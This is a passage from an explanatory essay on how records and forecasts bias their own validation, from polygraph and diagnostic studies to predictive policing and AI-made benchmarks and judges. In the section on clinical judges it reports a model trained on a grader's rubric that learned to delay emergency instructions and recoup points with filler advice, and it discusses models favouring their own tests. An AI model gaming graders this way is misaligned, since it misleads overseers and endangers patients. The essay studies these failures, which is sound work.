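
ks/(ks + 1 − s)

In the council's example, k = 3, so a coin flip would appear to catch 75% of the guilty. In Iacono's extreme case, guilty people who pass never confess, so k is infinite and a test that catches any guilty people appears to catch all of them.

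The size of the bias depends on *k*, and the defenders have some evidence that it is small. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, searched US Army investigation files for suspects who were certainly guilty. They found 177 who had confessed and 61 who had not but were shown to be guilty by other evidence, such as a surveillance tape or a urine test. If confessions select the easy cases, the charts of those who confessed should look more deceptive. Software scored all the charts, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

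This is a reasonable check of the polygraph on guilty suspects, partly because the army ran its other inquiries alongside the polygraph instead of waiting for the result. It is less informative about innocent suspects, only 16 of whom met the study's criteria. When Krapohl and colleagues counted inconclusive results as errors, the polygraph did no better than chance on them. Two of the three researchers worked at the US Defense Department's polygraph institute. Iacono, for his part, has been a prominent critic of the polygraph for decades.

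Iacono and Christopher Patrick studied Canadian police files in 1991, checking polygraph results against confessions that came from later investigation rather than from the interrogation after a failed test. The polygraph was right about only 57% of the innocent suspects. Iacono and Patrick couldn't estimate its accuracy for guilty suspects in the same way, because the police generally stopped investigating once someone had failed.

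Krapohl and colleagues suggest that the Canadian police may have made the test easy to fail, to avoid clearing anyone guilty. They also report a dispute about what counts as an error. One man failed the test after denying that he had stolen a diamond ring, and then admitted that his brother had stolen it and he had sold it. Honts says that Patrick and Iacono counted this result as an error. He thinks it wasn't one, because the man had intended to deceive the police about the theft.

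Honts and Thurber also cite a review of 215 exonerations that involved polygraph tests. Before their trials, 44 of the innocent people had passed and 23 had failed. If the test were no better than chance, about equal numbers would have passed and failed, or more would have failed if failing makes a conviction more likely. The counts are evidence that the polygraph does better than chance, but they probably overstate its accuracy, because a defence lawyer has more reason to mention a passed test than a failed one.

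Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on confessions by testing pairs of people who contradict each other. In the simplest version, exactly one of the two is lying, so if both pass or both fail, the test has made exactly one mistake. If errors are independent and occur at a rate *e*, the results will match in a fraction 2e(1 − e) of pairs. Matching results in 32% of pairs would therefore imply an error rate of 20%, without anyone having to know who lied. This method again depends on the errors being independent. An examiner who knows that the first person failed may be inclined to pass the second, and if the second person always got the opposite result, the test would appear to be perfect. Researchers were still arguing about how to estimate the polygraph's validity in 2021, when *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar and Iacono)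 replied to Ginton, who had written one of the paired studies.

Iacono's argument requires only that a coin flip and an excellent test could get the same score on confession cases, so it can hold even if the polygraph beats chance. The National Research Council found only 57 usable studies out of 194, and no field experiments. It judged that field studies tend to overestimate accuracy, but it also found that the test works well above chance and far below perfection, as summarised in APM Reports' *Inconclusive* (2016). Across the studies it reviewed, tests set to fail about 10% of innocent people caught between 43% and 100% of guilty people. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar argue in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) that the council's conclusions still stand, including that nobody knows the error rate.

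### Verification bias

The partial verification bias described in the first section causes a similar problem for doctors. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about how many of the other men have cancer.

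Suppose 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, take a test that catches 60% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative.

| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill, among those examined | Healthy, among those examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Negative | 40 | 810 | 4 | 81 |

Among the examined patients, the test caught 60 of the 64 who were ill, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. It cleared 81 of the 171 who were healthy, for an apparent specificity of 47%. These figures make the test look excellent at detecting illness but often wrong about healthy patients, when it is actually mediocre at detecting illness and rarely raises false alarms.

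*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983. It uses the illness rates among examined patients to estimate how many of the others are ill. Here, 4 of the 85 examined patients with negative results were ill. If the same share applies to all 850 patients who tested negative, 40 of them are ill, and the doctors recover the true sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90%.

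The correction assumes that among patients with the same test result, those whom doctors examine are no more likely to be ill than those they don't. Choosing patients at random would guarantee this, but doctors usually choose the ones who worry them. Suppose they still examine 85 of the 850 patients with negative results, but pick so well that 12 of them are ill. The correction then estimates that 120 of the 850 are ill and that the test's sensitivity is 33%, which is far below its true value.

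The correction also works badly when a study finds few false negatives. Even with random selection, the doctors would sometimes find two or seven ill patients among the 85 instead of four, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 75% or 46%.

Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray examination of the arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no signs of an embolism. Using follow-up is better than leaving these patients out, but it could miss a small embolism that causes no symptoms. Doctors can't always give every patient the X-ray examination, because it may be risky or unethical for someone who seems healthy.

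The Begg and Greenes correction would not fix the bias in the confession studies. In Iacono's thought experiment, 600 people pass the polygraph, and confessions establish the truth about only 20 of them, all innocent. The correction would therefore estimate that none of the 600 were guilty, when 300 were.

### Reputation when only some lies are caught

Online ratings can leave out a seller's lies in much the same way. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones who knows which ones are faulty. The seller can disclose a fault and lose the sale, or describe the phone as excellent. The platform records every disclosed fault as an honest report, but it records a lie only when somebody detects it. Good phones don't affect the rating, because the seller gains nothing by lying about them.

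Let *h* be the share of faulty phones that the seller describes honestly, and γ the probability that somebody detects a lie. Take a seller with 100 faulty phones who is honest about 50 of them, on a site where people detect 30% of lies. The platform records 50 honest reports and 15 lies, so the score is 50/65, or 77%. The other 35 lies leave no trace. In general, the score settles at

h/(h + γ(1 − h))

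If the platform had counted each undetected lie as an honest report, the score would have been 85%. Dropping the lies inflates the score less, but still leaves it well above the true rate of 50%.

The gap is largest for a seller who lies fairly often. With γ = 0.3, it reaches 29 percentage points when the seller is honest about roughly 35% of faulty phones and scores 65%. The gap is much smaller for a seller who lies about only 2% of faulty phones, but the score implies a lying rate of about 0.6%. A buyer comparing two nearly honest sellers sees less than a third of the difference in their lying rates.

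The model's score is a moving average that gives recent events more weight. The share of faulty phones affects how quickly the score moves but not where it settles, so a longer history doesn't remove the bias. More sales would bring the seller's score closer to 77%.

Readers who know γ can undo the distortion. If the score is *r*, they can calculate

h = γr/(1 − (1 − γ)r)

and a score of 77% then gives an honesty rate of 50%. In the model, this also removes any profit from managing the score. With the parameters that Arcaklioglu and Eksin use as their default, a seller can make a sale 42% of the time if buyers take the score at face value, but only 30% of the time if they correct it.

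However, informed buyers don't necessarily make the seller honest. If these buyers would lose more from a bad phone than they would gain from a good one, the seller's best policy is always to tell the truth. If they would lose less, the best policy is always to lie, because enough of them will take the risk even when they know that the seller always lies.

Finding γ, the share of lies that people detect, is harder. The platform's record leaves out the lies nobody caught, so buyers can't work out γ from the score, just as the woman in the library couldn't learn λ from the shelves. If they assumed that γ was 60% when it was really 30%, they would correct the 77% score to 67% and still overestimate the seller. Outside inspectors could estimate γ by checking a sample of phones.

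Arcaklioglu and Eksin also assume that people are equally likely to detect a lie whether or not anyone buys the phone, which fits inspections better than customer complaints. If only buyers can discover the lie, a higher score leads to more purchases and so more discoveries, which reduces the gap. Trust can therefore improve a record as well as damage it. The paper proves results about a model and contains no data on real sellers, so we can't use it to estimate how large these effects are on actual platforms.

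### Forecasts that decide where the police look

A crime forecast can determine which crimes enter police records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but last year the police sent 60 patrols to the north and 40 to the south. Each patrol finds one offence, so the record contains 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. A program trained on this record forecasts that 60% of offences will be in the north. If the police then send 60 of the next 100 patrols there and the rest to the south, they find 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south, as forecast.

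If they send every patrol to the district with the higher forecast, they find 100 offences in the north and none in the south. They would find the same even if the south had twice as much drug dealing.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this problem in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran an algorithm published by the developers of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, on the city's police records of drug crime and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, and the algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

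Lum and Isaac then simulated what would happen if extra patrols increased the number of recorded crimes in the targeted places by 20%. When they fed these crimes back into the algorithm, its forecasts for the same places rose further. The survey is imperfect because people may lie about drugs, and using them differs from selling them. But the police had no influence on it, so it could reveal a pattern that the police records could not.

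In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of each colour eventually settles down, but early chance finds can make it settle at almost any value. If one district has even a slightly higher crime rate, it ends up with nearly all the patrols.

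They also propose a remedy, which is to add fewer balls for discoveries in a district that the police already visit often. If 80% of patrols go to the north, the police count a discovery there with a probability of 20%, and one in the south with a probability of 80%. The lower chance of counting each discovery in the north offsets the greater number of visits, so the additions to the urn reflect the districts' true crime rates. This works only if the police still visit both districts, because there are no discoveries to reweight from a district they never visit.

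Crime reports from residents depend less on patrols. Ensign and colleagues found that including them weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. The weaker loop helps to explain a more reassuring result from a field experiment in Los Angeles, which randomly assigned days to patrol maps drawn by an algorithm or by human analysts. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two groups of days.

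The forecasts in that experiment concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, whereas drug offences are mostly discovered by officers looking for them. Like the algorithm, the analysts worked from police records, so the comparison can show whether the algorithm was worse than they were, but it can't rule out that both repeated an older bias. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol.

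### Forecasts that change the outcome

The patrols in the last example changed what the police recorded but not necessarily how much crime there was. Other forecasts, like the review that closed the bistro, change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such forecasts, and calls a forecasting model performatively stable if it best fits the outcomes that occur when people act on its forecasts.

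Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if nobody made a forecast. The bank raises its interest rates when it expects defaults, and the higher payments cause more defaults, so the default rate is 10% plus half of the forecast. A first forecast of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. The bank updates its forecast to 15% and gets 17.5%, then 18.75%, moving towards 20%. At 20%, the forecast is exactly right and the bank has no reason to change it, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the forecast.

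The updates settle here because each point added to the forecast adds only half a point to defaults. If it added more than one, every update would make the next error larger. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the model's loss function, the penalty for errors that it minimises, is well behaved. They also show that a stable model need not have the lowest error once its influence on outcomes is counted.

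Checking a forecast's accuracy can't show whether the forecast affected the outcome. If a bank correctly forecasts a default rate of 20%, its record looks the same whether the interest rates it based on that forecast contributed to the defaults or the rate would have been 20% anyway. Distinguishing the two would require varying the forecast or finding borrowers whose interest rates didn't depend on it.

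### Medical warnings that prevent what they predict

When a medical model's warnings help staff prevent harm, the model can look less accurate than it is, just as raising the bridge made the engineer's flood forecast look wrong. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn staff about patients who may deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 200, of whom 80 would deteriorate without extra care. Of the 800 it does not flag, 20 would deteriorate. The table shows how the model's apparent performance changes as staff get better at helping the flagged patients.

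| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Apparent sensitivity | Warnings that appear correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4% |

If the staff prevented every deterioration among the flagged patients, the model would appear to have been wrong about all 200. The record would contain no false entries, but it wouldn't show what would have happened without the warning.

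If the hospital uses this record to update the model, the new version learns that patients with these warning signs usually recover, but not that they recover because someone intervened. It then flags fewer of them, and the patients it misses may not get the care that kept earlier patients safe.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often clinicians acted on the warnings and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. This means it raised many more false alarms when set to flag nine in ten of the patients who died.

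A hospital's use of one model could also spoil the training data for another that it had never used. The model for deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use. The researchers simulated the interventions in this study, and the size of the loss depended on their assumptions about those interventions.

Field evidence suggests that warnings can change outcomes enough for this to matter. Escobar and colleagues (2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*) studied a warning system as the health care provider Kaiser Permanente introduced it hospital by hospital. They compared patients who set off an alert with similar patients at hospitals without the system yet, whose scores would have set one off. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was about 16% lower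 where staff received the alerts.

The hospitals did not introduce the system in random order, so other improvements may account for some of the difference. But if the alerts did prevent these deaths, checking the model against the record of deaths would count some of the saved patients as false alarms. Patients at the hospitals without alerts allow a fairer test of the model, because nobody there had acted on its scores. The study measured the benefit of the alerts but did not test what happens to a model retrained on the results.

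A medical forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon and doctors withhold a demanding treatment for that reason, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) give the example of radiotherapy in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook on average, but may benefit more from the treatment. If doctors reserve it for patients with a better forecast, the others die sooner, and the model distinguishes the two groups better than before.

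Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found a problem with a common reassurance, that a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after a hospital starts to use it. If the model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients and the rate is 30% both times, the forecast may be reliable, but decisions based on it have not changed that group's outcomes.

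## Benchmarks and graders made by AI

Companies that test language models rarely have a later outcome to check against, as a hospital does when it learns which patients died. They use a benchmark instead, which is a set of questions with an answer key. People used to do nearly all the work of writing the questions, supplying the answers, grading the responses and correcting errors in the key. AI systems now do part of the work at every stage, and sometimes the system being tested is one of them.

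### Tests that a model writes for itself

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to set, take and mark a translation test. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little text online for models to learn from (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. The researchers converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

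| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first, so at most one of the three tests can be right about the winner. Claude ranked itself 0.55 of a place higher than the other two models did on average. The gap was 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. These figures are too consistent to be chance, but they probably overstate each model's bias, because a rival that favours itself also pushes the other two down.

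The researchers then had the same models write the questions but used an unrelated scoring program to grade the answers. GPT-4.1's advantage on its own test fell only to 0.24, whereas Gemini's fell to 0.12 and Claude's to 0.09. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore seems to have come from writing the questions, and most of Claude's from grading the answers.

A model can gain from writing the questions because it tends to repeat itself in a language it handles poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and Gemini translated its own garbled text better than its rivals did. When the researchers kept only the 50 most varied of every 200 texts, the advantage from writing the questions shrank for all three models. In another version, the models also wrote a reference translation for each text, and they produced texts that were easier for them to translate. Gemini's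 error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Such a test leaves out cases that the model would have got wrong, as the mushroom pickers' record does.

The researchers recommend writing tests in languages that models know well, where they found much less self-preference. This didn't work for every model. On a separate test of open-ended chat, GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 of a place in English and Korean, roughly the same as in Bemba. The three models also ranked weaker open-source models fairly consistently, so a test written by AI may still be good enough when models differ widely in quality.

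If the model also writes the answer key, the whole key repeats the model's own claims, so λ is 1. The model will score 100% as long as it gives the same answers twice. *Silencer* (2025) studies tests of this kind and finds that some models do worse than expected on AI-written tests in general. A model can therefore have an unfair advantage on its own test without scoring especially high on it. Comparing that score with the model's scores on tests that other models wrote can show whether it has this advantage.

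### Answer keys and the people who label them

Tests of factual accuracy often use Wikipedia as the answer key. One of the best known is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. The model being tested writes a person's biography, which is split into short claims, and the score is the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports. In the automated version, language models both split the text and check the claims.

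The score measures how often the model agrees with Wikipedia, so a true fact counts against the model if Wikipedia omits it. Language models also train on Wikipedia. A high score therefore partly reflects how well the model remembers the articles used as the answer key, a problem called leakage, and is weaker evidence of how well it would describe someone who has no article. The test is strictly circular only where someone has pasted the model's text into the article, which is still rare.

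Errors can also spread from one answer key to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of test-takers' abilities to flag suspicious labels, which the researchers then inspected by hand. Some of these labels came from older automatic judges or from flawed rules, such as one that preferred a very short answer to a detailed one with a planted mistake, even when the missing detail mattered more than the mistake. Others came from earlier benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers had assumed the old labels were correct and copied them into new tests, sometimes in many variants. A wrong label from an early AI judge can therefore stay in use long after people would have stopped trusting that judge.

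Benchmark developers can't assume that a person wrote a label just because they paid a person to write it. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to summarise texts, and estimated that about 30% used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The estimate comes from one task and an early period of chatbot use, so it is a poor guide to today's rate.

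Employers sometimes show annotators the AI's answer to save time. Even experts may then follow the AI, as the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did. In a study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls this deference to the AI the rubber-stamp effect. It suggests adding deliberately wrong labels to the work and rewarding annotators who catch them. If annotators miss most of the planted errors, they are probably missing real ones too.

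### Judges that favour their relatives

Many responses, such as poems or advice about a job, can't be checked against an answer key, so companies often have an AI judge compare two responses and choose the better one. Stopping a model from judging its own work is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough, because the judge may have helped train the model it is judging.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged contests between these trained copies on two standard benchmarks.

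Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The researchers calculated this excess for both judges in each pair and averaged the two results.

| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
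| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large bias included Gemini. The scores near zero don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased, because the measure only compares two judges with each other. If both judges overrated the same style, their scores would agree and the measure would detect no bias.

In comparisons between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series. Student models trained on a teacher's answers benefited much more from the bias than those trained only on which of two answers the teacher preferred.

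The judges generally couldn't recognise their students' writing, but a small program trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up habits of style and format. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove the style roughly halved the bias between the GPT and Gemini judges. On examples that people had also labelled, adjusting the judge's verdicts with a separate set of cases reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but giving the judge different instructions didn't help.

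An AI judge can favour a model that it didn't teach if the two make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, models whose errors resembled the judge's got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This finding is a correlation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing anything else about it.

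Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model that judges answers from its own knowledge also underrates models better than itself, because it marks their right answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong.

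Those models are now old, but the pattern seems to have lasted. In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as between two Gemini judges. The average across all six leading judges was 0.44, so together they provided about as much information as 1.9 independent judges. The correlation between a leading judge and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07. Choosing a judge from a rival company is therefore a weak safeguard if both companies are at the frontier, and a less accurate judge may sometimes be more useful as a second opinion.

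Having several models vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### A search engine that contains its own examiner

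A developer can also build the judge into the product it grades. Search researchers have traditionally paid people to decide which documents are relevant to a query, then scored each search engine by how high it ranked those documents. An AI system called Umbrela can now judge relevance instead. Dietz and colleagues used it to show what happens when a search engine uses the same judge that evaluates it.

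Researchers took 60 search systems from a 2024 competition, few of which contained an AI judge. Umbrela, an AI judge, and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then reordered every system's results using Umbrela's relevance labels, and again compared Umbrela's ranking of the systems with the assessors' ranking.

| | Original systems | Systems reordered by Umbrela |
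|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which Umbrela and people disagreed | About 8% | 18% |
| Rank correlation between Umbrela and people | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Among the top 20 reordered systems, the correlation was only 0.44. Umbrela scored twelve of the reordered systems above 0.95 out of 1, which would suggest they had almost no room to improve. Human assessors scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72.

But the reordering did improve the results according to the human assessors. A search company would be right to use Umbrela in its product, but would then need another way to measure how much the product had improved. The experiment is an extreme case because the systems were graded with the same labels they had used. A developer who only used a similar prompt or model would probably get a smaller boost, and might not know about it.

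### When the judge's scores choose the treatment

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to medicine. An AI judge may begin by measuring how good a clinical system is, but once a team uses the scores to select a prompt or train a model, the judge becomes part of the intervention it was supposed to measure.

Their example is an AI scribe that writes up a patient's visit and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. They cite a study of eight judge designs that were good at detecting false or altered statements but did little better than chance at noticing that a fact was missing. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't fix this. Checking the note for each fact in the transcript, one at a time, helped somewhat.

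Suppose a hospital tries two prompts for its AI scribe, and each note has at most one kind of error. The judge detects every wrong dose but misses every omission.

| | Notes with a wrong dose | Notes with an omission | Notes the judge passes | Notes with neither error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 10% | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Prompt B | 4% | 15% | 96% | 81% |

The hospital selects prompt B, and three times as many notes now leave something out. Nobody has retrained the scribe or tried to cheat. If the hospital repeats the exercise with fifty prompts, it has more chances to find one whose errors the judge can't detect.

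There is some evidence of circular validation with AI graders. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, developers trained a model for medical consultations on a judge's rubric, a list of items that each earned points. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, according to criteria that physicians had written and the developers had held back. In another study, a new prompt appeared to reduce unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points. The reduction was 13.1 points when measured with a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

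They therefore want separate evidence that the judge detects clinically important errors and that the changed system is better than the old one. The second kind should come from clinicians who had no part in building the judge and don't know which system wrote which note. They acknowledge that these requirements are proposals and that 19 of their 66 references are preprints. Current practice falls well short of the proposed requirements. Of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no expert check, and the others used a median of three experts.

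### Anthropic's ratings of Claude's work

AI companies also use their own models to rate things without an answer key. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

A model is therefore rating how important its own role was, or that of a closely related model. It might exaggerate that role or give people too much credit, and the index alone can't show which. The best available comparison is a different rating task, described in *Nine Raters, One Index*. Nine models applied the same instructions to the same job tasks, and the share of British jobs they rated as highly exposed to AI ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. They agreed much more on how the jobs ranked. Rerunning the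 same model changed the ratings little, but switching to another version from the same company changed them as much as switching companies did.

An AI judge's instructions can affect its results as much as the choice of model. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three AI scribes in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

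This makes the figure of 26% hard to interpret on its own. The rise since February is better evidence if the same model rated both months with the same instructions. Anthropic could check the 26% figure by asking the staff who worked on a random sample of projects to rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. The staff would have biases too, but probably different ones from Claude's.

### What AI judges do well

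The main argument for AI judges is that people can't do the work. One company's software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, too many for doctors to reread. In private search and coaching services, the developers may not be allowed to look at the conversations. Without an AI judge, most of these texts would go unchecked.

AI judges can also be more consistent than people. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) used a model to compare the criticisms in AI-written peer reviews with those from human reviewers. Another model checked 191 of these comparisons twice, and its two sets of verdicts agreed on 96.9% of them. By contrast, three urologists applying the same guidelines to the same 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. Consistency is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but a consistent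 judge can still make the same mistake every time.

The evidence that AI graders agree with experts is stronger than critics sometimes suggest. Umbrela ranked the original search systems in nearly the same order as human assessors did. In the study of Google's AI Overviews, human reviewers accepted nearly all of the AI verdicts they checked. AI judges seem to do best when they can compare a claim with a document or when a question has a definite answer. Li and colleagues found the least favouritism on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming.

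Overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose doctors and an AI judge each read 100 notes and disagree on ten, of which five are unsafe notes that the judge passed and five are safe notes that it rejected. The agreement rate is 90% whether 50 of the notes were unsafe or only five, but the judge caught 45 of the unsafe notes in the first case and none in the second. In one evaluation of a children's medical system, AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked to pass or fail each answer, they passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that the physicians considered unsafe.

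An AI judge is most useful where someone has measured how often it misses each important kind of error, and where the system under test has not been tuned to get high scores from it. The second condition is harder to meet because developers want to use a cheap, fast judge for tuning.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Even answer keys that people write without AI help contain errors, and as models improve, a growing share of the models' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the key. Leaving those errors uncorrected would unfairly lower the best models' scores, but letting a model correct them would make the check circular.

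SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, shows how large this effect can be. It grades a model's solution by running tests on the code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them write what a faulty test expected. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

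OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark tests, so it had an interest in the result. But it didn't just give its models the missing points, and in September Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark as flawed.

Epoch had similar trouble with its own benchmark, FrontierMath. In June 2026, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest level from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on that level. Epoch doesn't sell any of the models it tests, although OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark. In mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a proof can also show that the old answer key was wrong, no matter who first suspected the error.

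Auditors naturally begin with the questions that models get wrong, which favours the models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 60 mistakes in its key. On 30 of them, the model gave the right answer and lost a point. On the other 30, it made the same mistake as the key and gained a point. An audit of the model's apparent errors would find only the first 30 and raise its score by three percentage points. An audit of every question would not change the score. OpenAI's audit of the often-failed problems had this limitation, since a test that wrongly accepts bad code would make a problem look easy. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) has the same limitation, because its experts sorted only apparent model errors into real errors, correct answers that the grader had misread, and faulty questions or keys. This is a sensible way to find out why a model lost points, but it can't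 identify points the model gained by mistake.

Another shortcut is to look for questions on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked 1,500 questions about images this way and found 134 on which every model with a readable answer chose the same option, which was not the one in the key. The researchers describe these only as candidates for correction. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% expected by chance.

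Models that share misconceptions can agree on a wrong answer, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of an error in a benchmark's answer key. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 keyed answers are wrong, and three models all give the right answer on 30 of those questions. On the other 950, each model is wrong 20% of the time and has three wrong options to choose from. If their errors are independent, all three will pick the same wrong option on about one question, so when they agree on an answer that differs from the key, they are right about 97% of the time. But if shared misconceptions lead them to pick the same wrong option on 4% of the 950 questions, they will wrongly contradict the key 38 times and be right in only 30 of 68 cases. Changing the key in all 68 cases would remove 30 errors and introduce 38, all of them errors the models share.

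When models share errors, the answer key usually isn't the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found that they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

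Anyone should be allowed to report a suspected error, including the company whose model lost the point. The decision should rest on evidence that would convince someone who had never seen the model's answer, such as a proof, a source document or a written software specification. Ideally, the person deciding would see the two answers without knowing which came from the key. Auditors should also check a random sample of questions on which the model and the key agree. Jin did something close to this in the peer-review study. He named circularity as a risk because AI was evaluating AI, and he had people settle every disagreement between the models and review a random sample of the agreements.

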